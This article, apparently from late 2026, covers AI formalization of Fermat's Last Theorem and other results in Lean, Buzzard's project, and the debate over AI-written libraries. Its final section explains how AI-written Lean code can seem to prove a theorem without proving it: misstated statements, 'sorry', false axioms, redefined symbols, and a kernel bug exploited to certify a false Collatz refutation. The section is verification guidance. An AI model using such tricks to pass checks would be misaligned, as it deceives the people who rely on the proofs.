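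Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* says the claim about the prime 3 reduces relatively easily to a theorem that Jean-Marc Fontaine proved in the 1980s. The claims about lifting and families are deeper and use the methods that Wiles introduced. For these, the blueprint relies on potential modularity, which means showing that a representation comes from a modular form over some larger totally real field rather than over the rational numbers. If that field has even degree, one can work with automorphic forms built from quaternions, which are easier to define algebraically than modular forms.

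The new route doesn't make the proof any shorter to formalize in Lean, since it still needs a modularity lifting theorem and many older results. But current research in the Langlands program uses these methods, so the definitions Buzzard adds to mathlib should be useful to number theorists who have no interest in Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Progress up to the London workshop

Buzzard gave the project its "grand opening" in a seminar talk, *On the ingredients for Fermat* (2024). *Formalizing Fermat* (2025) mentioned in its abstract that formalization had already found flaws in some old mathematics. He spent most of 2025 with several collaborators defining a space of automorphic forms and proving that it has finite dimension. Mathematicians knew this result in the 1960s, so he could have assumed it, but he proved it because he wanted the definitions in mathlib.

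In early 2026 Buzzard lectured on the whole argument to doctoral students, working out exactly which theorems of the 1980s imply Fermat's Last Theorem. He found nothing that particularly worried him. His doctoral student Andrew Yang had begun formalizing the modularity lifting theorem.

By then AI systems could formalize long texts. In March a team at Meta had used 13,000 AI agents to formalize a 700-page combinatorics textbook in a week, for $100,000. Buzzard joked in Exeter that he could spend the grant on a round-the-world cruise and have a machine formalize all of Fermat when he came back in 2028. He did not expect this to work, because every success so far had involved definitions that were short or already in mathlib. When he asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, which are modular forms over a totally real field, its first answer was wrong, the second less wrong and the third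 nearly right. By then he thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself. He was confident that by 2029 he could reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s, but said he could not "really see a path towards formalizing all of it" by then. He challenged the AI developers to formalize Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a 150-page paper.

In June, Buzzard changed his mind about what was possible, as he recounts in the Xena post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, including hard theorems of class field theory. The year before, formalizing this part of number theory had seemed to him a "fantasy".

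From 6 to 10 July Buzzard ran a workshop in London to see whether AI could formalize the prerequisites of his proof. Logos Research, a company with its own formalization tool, paid for the workshop. Buzzard needed the theory of finite flat group schemes, which are finite groups defined by polynomial equations that vary well from one prime to another. He had two AI models write an exposition from classic papers and gave it to Logos. On the first day the tool produced an explicit counterexample to a claim in the exposition. Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read it.

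The day after the workshop, a mathematician sent him Sol's answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck in the same area. In an ordinary finite group of order n, raising any element to the nth power gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for group schemes, and Sol had found one of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page argument and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. He checked the statement and compiled the 1,076 lines in less than five minutes.

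### Eleven days in August

On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem had been the only one not yet formalized on a list of 100 that the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk had kept for twenty years as a benchmark for proof assistants.

Claude's first attempts failed because the agents, copies of the model working in parallel, lost track of what the others had done. Anthropic then moved them to a platform called Prove2Me. Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen built it with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Peng also works at Anthropic. An agent on Prove2Me can prove a theorem by assuming other statements that nobody has proved yet, and post those statements for other agents to prove. The platform stores the resulting tree, with each statement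 described in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it.

Under this arrangement, work on a proof is wasted if the proof depends on a false statement, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last morning one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

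The run began on 7 August. On the fifth morning, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. On the eleventh day they completed the case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that they needed, and at ten that night they proved the last open statement. The people involved suggested priorities and offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

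The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times as many lines as mathlib. It follows the classical route, as Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor set it out in 1995. Claude proved the deep theorems, including Mazur's and Ribet's, only in the special cases that the argument requires, so it partly met Buzzard's challenge.

Anthropic's proof also drew on Buzzard's project. The opening reduction to the Frey curve follows the Imperial blueprint, and Claude adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalization by Alex Best, Christopher Birkbeck, Riccardo Brasca and Eric Rodriguez. Those four had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for odd regular primes, a case Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century. (These are unrelated to the regular primes in Buzzard's slope conjectures.) Anthropic's proof needs their result because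 its version of Mazur's argument covers only p ≥ 17. The smallest irregular prime is 37, so their result covers every odd prime below 17.

Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimated a cost of $300,000 by multiplying the six billion tokens (words or parts of words) that the agents wrote by the list price of a comparable model. The estimate excludes staff time and the text the agents read.

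### Buzzard's check

Buzzard received Anthropic's first email at a music festival in Wales. He thought the sender was a crank and learned the news a week later. He then compiled the code on a machine lent by Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This took nearly 20 times as long as compiling mathlib. He also ran Comparator, a program that checks whether the theorem is the intended one and whether the proof uses only permitted axioms. He reported in the Xena post *FLT* (2026) that the code "checks out".

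A flaw in Lean itself could still have let an agent prove something false. To look for signs of this, Buzzard asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the lines it found, about 100 in all. They set up a convenient tactic and did nothing suspicious, and he concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely. New York magazine reports that a relative of Buzzard's works at Anthropic, but the code is public, so anyone can repeat the check.

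### Does the project still have a purpose?

Buzzard had promised that by 2029 he would reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Claude proved all of it three years before that deadline, which is an argument for stopping his project. Buzzard accepted that Anthropic had achieved some of his aims and gone much further than he had promised. He wrote that the result adds "nothing" mathematically, because it follows the early literature on a theorem he was already 99.9 percent sure of. He was excited because the same methods could soon check the Langlands program, where he is much less sure that the proofs are complete.

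But he still owed the EPSRC the additions to mathlib and the document explaining the modern proof. Anthropic had formalized a different proof, and he guessed that the company would consider its job done. Even if he is right about that, an AI system might still be able to write the document, and his April forecast about definitions had held for only four months. The contributions to mathlib are a stronger reason to continue, unless other people can take what they need from Claude's code.

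On that point, Buzzard has put his name to two statements that seem to conflict. In Anthropic's announcement, he said that the products of autoformalization "are now robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that this piece of code "probably has little ongoing value".

He also told Anthropic that "the proof is multi-layered", which is well supported as a description of how the agents worked. They built thousands of theorems on top of one another, and about 7 percent of the final code, excluding boilerplate, came from failed attempts. The October post is about whether mathematicians will use the result for anything else. It cites a 2026 AI formalization of a sphere-packing theorem. The people already working on that theorem tried to clean up the AI's code, but found it better to discard it and start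 again, still with help from AI.

Justin Asher audited Claude's proof in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026). He had one AI agent compare selected passages of the original papers with the code, and a second agent challenge its findings. The final theorem is correctly stated, and the audit established no mathematical error, but anyone trying to reuse the proof would find that several intermediate results are narrower than their names suggest. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor call an elliptic curve modular if, among other equivalent conditions, there is a nonconstant map to it from a modular curve. Claude's definition requires only a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's point counts modulo almost all primes. Number theorists know how to get from one to the other, but Asher did not find that step in the code. Similarly, Claude's definition of when a representation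 modulo p comes from a modular form covers only Frey curves.

These shortcuts are harmless in a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem but a serious drawback in a library, where the next user may have a different curve or need the map itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not yet in a form mathlib would accept. Even if someone rewrote it, it would still need human review, because mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and the reviewers already have more than 600 active submissions waiting. Asher examined only a selection of the results, and an AI system might be able to generalize the rest quickly. Still, the evidence so far favours the October verdict. Buzzard cannot yet put Claude's files into mathlib, although Claude could adapt files from the Imperial project.

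Buzzard has no intention of ending the project, according to Avigad and colleagues. As of April, he planned to have a blueprint by the end of 2026 that would let readers start at the theorem and work down, opening each step to see its proof. Most of the formal proof of the modern route would still have to be written, and he has funding for it until September 2029.

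## What a machine-checked proof is worth when AI writes it

Less than two years before he compiled Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard doubted that AI was close to research mathematics. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved a quarter of FrontierMath, a secret set of hard questions whose answers a program can mark. Buzzard replied on the Xena blog that research mathematicians need to prove theorems and seldom need to find a number, and that a person still had to mark any proof written in ordinary language.

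In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Buzzard pointed out that developers tested their systems mainly on such problems, according to *Imperial mathematician receives grant to formalise theorems with AI* in the student newspaper Felix. He still saw no "killer app" in early 2026, when he wrote the Xena post *Accelerating mathematics*. Experts were using language models to brainstorm, search the literature and answer intermediate questions, while amateurs were using them to write long documents announcing breakthroughs, which "do not survive 5 minutes of expert scrutiny".

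### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n pairs. Erdős got more by shrinking the grid so that each point has others one unit away in many directions. If one unit equals five grid steps, each point far from the edge has 12 others at unit distance, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², and the total approaches 6n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this method allows, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

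ChatGPT disproved the conjecture on 20 May 2026. A disproof needs one fixed ε for which arbitrarily large sets of points break the bound. The proof obtains these sets using a 1960s theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, which shows that certain towers of ever larger number systems never end. Several mathematicians had checked the argument before the announcement and vouched for it. In his July post on Xena, Buzzard wrote that he knew many of them and trusted "a few".

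Buzzard first asked whether the proof was in Lean, and it was not. Six days later the Fields medallist Michael Freedman told him that a system built by Freedman's company, Logical Intelligence, had formalized the whole paper. Buzzard and his postdoc Thomas Browning read the code and found that it disproved Erdős's conjecture only by assuming the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, whose proof takes more than 100 pages. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. OpenAI's Sol had written its 1.2 million lines of Lean, which changed Buzzard's mind about what was possible. He found some of the code "horrible" and some of it decent. Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million lines. Buzzard concluded in the Xena post that large AI-written developments of mathematics were now "inevitable".

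The group scheme that Sol found in July was much smaller. A group scheme assigns a group to every ring of a suitable kind. A single algebra, called a Hopf algebra, completely describes a finite group scheme, and the size of the algebra is the scheme's order. Sol's example has order 4, but some fourth powers in it are not the identity. Deligne had proved that this cannot happen in a commutative group scheme, so Grothendieck's question was about noncommutative ones. Every ordinary group of order 4 is commutative, so Sol's noncommutative example has no counterpart among ordinary groups.

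Buzzard could check the Lean version in five minutes because its statement used only definitions from mathlib. Human reviewers had already made sure that "Hopf algebra" in mathlib means what mathematicians mean by it. At his suggestion, the mathematician who had sent him the example submitted it to the library.

At lunch on 14 July, a colleague at Imperial said that such an easy counterexample showed only that people had not thought enough about the problem. Buzzard did not mention that he had once worked hard on it for a week. Later that month, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified it by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. A reader can check such a counterexample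 by calculation, without trusting a library or an expert.

### The Annals Challenge

Most new theorems are harder to check, because they concern objects that mathlib does not yet define. In August 2026 Buzzard's team published Lean statements of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, without proofs. Hales had proposed a database of such statements in the 2017 lecture that drew Buzzard to formalization.

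The money came from the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs with the trading firm XTX Markets as founding donor. According to Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, it pays for four researchers over two years. Buzzard argued there that accelerating formalization is "a necessary part of accelerating mathematics itself". In *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*, Renaissance Philanthropy promises hundreds of statements, which would give AI systems clear targets to prove.

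The 50 statements cover about a fifth of the papers that the *Annals* has published since 2020, and Xena's *The Annals Challenge* asks other people to add more. Covering close to all of them is difficult because a main theorem might mention something like the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold, a structure from geometry. Before anyone can state that theorem in Lean, someone has to define the category and everything its definition depends on that isn't already in mathlib. For the first 50, the team wrote many new definitions and added them to mathlib, where anyone can use them for other theorems.

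Some of the most famous open problems need the same work before they can be stated in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The statement alone needed more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib.

### Grief, and 722 papers

On 1 October, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard sorted his colleagues' reactions by Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief. He put the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work, under denial. Scholze, a prominent member, had said he would "die on that hill". Buzzard cited the mathematician Vlad Lazic as an example of anger.

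Buzzard used the heading "bargaining" for an advisory group of senior mathematicians, including three Fields medallists. OpenAI had said that an internal model had produced many significant results, which the company had not yet released. The group asked the leading AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, release results responsibly, and help pay for people to understand them. Buzzard's examples of "depression" came from people he knew, including a doctoral student who had been stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt. The student then wondered what the point of the work was.

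Buzzard himself woke up every morning excited. He allowed that some of these people would deny they were grieving, and the scheme does fit some of them badly. Scholze, for example, does not deny that AI can prove hard theorems, but he complains about what people get from the proofs. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found an elliptic curve of rank 29 (one with 29 independent rational points of infinite order), they explained the geometry behind it. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came as equations without such an explanation, and Scholze said, "We didn't *learn* anything really". Buzzard agreed that prize-winning results have long brought new understanding as well as a theorem.

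He objected more strongly to OpenAI's secrecy. According to Alonso's *Reseña de «To grieve, or not to grieve? (Mathematics and AI)»* (2026), he called it a form of censorship that made researchers waste time on problems already solved.

OpenAI ended that secrecy five days later by publishing 722 papers on 372 open problems. The model had spent an average of three hours on each result, and the papers name no author except "OpenAI", as Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) notes. Within a day the company withdrew three papers and revised 14 more, according to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error, and none had come with Lean code. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said he had cried that night and that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research". Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians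 Weep*, also quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who felt exhilarated on some days but described "enormous grief".

### Whether to formalize everything

Now that AI can write millions of lines of Lean, some people want to formalize all of mathematics at once. They include Asher, who audited Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman. Much of the case for speed follows from Buzzard's complaints about the literature. Some proofs exist only in the heads of ageing experts, and a formal proof would outlast them. Untidy code is less of a drawback than it seems, since a better model can rewrite it later and Lean will reject any rewrite that breaks the proof. Waiting for mathlib's human reviewers could take decades.

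The classification of finite simple groups, one of Buzzard's own examples, is the best evidence for this view. By November 2026, the company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification that an AI system wrote.

Buzzard, Jeremy Avigad, Johan Commelin and four other Lean users set out a different position on 16 October. They too want a formal version of all, or almost all, of mathematics. But nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so they think a formal proof of it is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They want to generalize theorems, connect distant fields and improve definitions. They expect AI systems to write formal proofs as they work, with Lean catching each false step. This requires a large library with definitions good enough to build on.

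Avigad and colleagues treat new theorems differently from known results. OpenAI's written solution of the Navier–Stokes problem was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that it was right. For known results, they hold that a "lousy formalization" is "worse than no formalization at all". A huge library that nobody uses would waste millions of dollars. It could also discourage people from doing the work properly and disrupt the habits of credit and explanation that research depends on.

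They also acknowledge that some of their closest colleagues strongly oppose large-scale formalization by AI. Critics of AI in mathematics have several grounds for this. *Reseña de «Can AI truly prove anything?»* (Alonso, 2026) summarizes an essay that separates results that are "simply correct" from those that are "mathematically proved", meaning that people understand them. According to the essay, mathematicians who settle for the first kind may lose the ability to produce the second. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montréal, believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Harris objects to the companies, and wrote in Silicon Reckoner that even academics who had held out were being "frog-marched" into paying for the industry's services. A formal library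 of all mathematics that only AI systems could write and maintain would make that dependence permanent.

The dispute over sphere packing tests all three positions. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π⁴/384 of space, about 25 percent. A team was still formalizing her proof in February 2026 when the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish the job. Avigad and colleagues, who belong to the same community as the team, say the company "tried to hijack" the project. They concede that the company gave an impressive demonstration of the technology, but say it contributed nothing else to mathematics. The team eventually discarded the company's code and wrote its own with AI's help.

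This is good evidence that a correct formal proof can be useless to the people best placed to use it. It does not show that bad code is worse than none, because the team carried on. Showing that would require a case where people abandoned a careful project because a machine had already produced a careless version. The episode also gives little support to opposing all use of AI, since the people who rejected the machine's code chose to write the replacement with AI.

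Elsewhere mathematicians have built on work by AI. Avigad and colleagues cite the unit distance result and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, although others may have taken ideas from these more than code. Code reuse is clearer in the study of Banach lattices, which are spaces of functions or similar objects that one can add, measure and compare in size. David Muñoz-Lahoz, a specialist in the area, used AI to build the core of a reusable Lean library within two months, then taught others to contribute. Mitchell Taylor reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that more than a dozen people in that research community have now verified their papers in Lean. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor himself knew enough to check the statements of his own theorems. Introducing Taylor's post, Buzzard suspected that he would not have believed it in 2024.

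Muñoz-Lahoz meant his code for other people from the start and knew which definitions they would need, whereas Math, Inc. was trying to complete one theorem. That difference supports the October position, but the two months suggest that a careful library need not be slow to build, which supports Asher and Lichtman. The sphere-packing code also dates from February, when by Taylor's account AI wrote "extremely poor" Lean. The quality has improved dramatically since then, so the case is weaker evidence of what a team would do with such code today.

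### Four questions about Lean code

About 290 of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code. On 12 November Buzzard explained how much confidence that should give a reader by posing four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it.

A Lean statement can compile without matching the informal statement it is meant to express. Buzzard's example is a definition named FermatsLastTheorem, which states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version requires a, b and c to be positive. Lean compiles the false version because a definition only has to make sense, but it would reject any attempted proof.

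A formal statement that misstates the theorem is more dangerous if it happens to be true, because it can then have a valid proof. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 papers, or one in eight, the code did not state the main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, which says that a certain measure of a ring's complexity cannot decrease when passing to a suitable larger ring. The main theorem in the code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. According to Xena, OpenAI never claimed that the code stated every main theorem. The company had offered the code as an accompaniment to each paper, and Buzzard had the impression that it published before some of the formalizations were finished.

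Even an expert may be unable to tell by reading whether a formal statement is right. Axiom states the classification of finite simple groups using an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines and include those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably omit a group that exists, and the theorem would be false. This argument rules out errors that make the statement too strong, but not a definition so loose that it admits groups it should exclude.

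Lean hasn't checked a proof until the code compiles. Compiling a small file is easy, but Claude's 13 million lines needed a borrowed machine. AI-written code should also run in a sandbox, because a Lean file can contain commands that delete the reader's files.

Buzzard's third question, as quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, is "Does the code prove the theorem as stated?" Code can compile without proving it. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and it lets an author add axioms, including false ones. An author can also change what the symbols mean, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns. If someone redefines powers so that aⁿ is always 1, Fermat's Last Theorem becomes 1 + 1 ≠ 1, which is easy to prove in Lean. For this reason, Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code and sets out a series of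 increasingly strict checks. Buzzard ran Comparator on Claude's proof to rule out such tricks.

**"Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"** The kernel is the small program that makes the final check on every proof. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean refutation of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's refutation relied on a bug rather than a real exception to the conjecture. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement, even under Comparator.

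An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the false proof. It did not have the kernel's bug, but according to Lean's release note of 28 July, Kumar had exploited a separate bug in nanoda at the same time. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

Lean's developers responded with more checkers and a proof about one of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of those four, con-leche, under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that, if set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the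 reasoning slightly circular, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. But a false proof would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

Buzzard had no reason to think OpenAI's papers would fail these tests, but nobody had yet run all four on many of them. Programs can do most of the work for the last three, but the first still depends on someone who knows the mathematics. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it. They could also compare its statement of the hypothesis with one that mathlib's maintainers had already checked.
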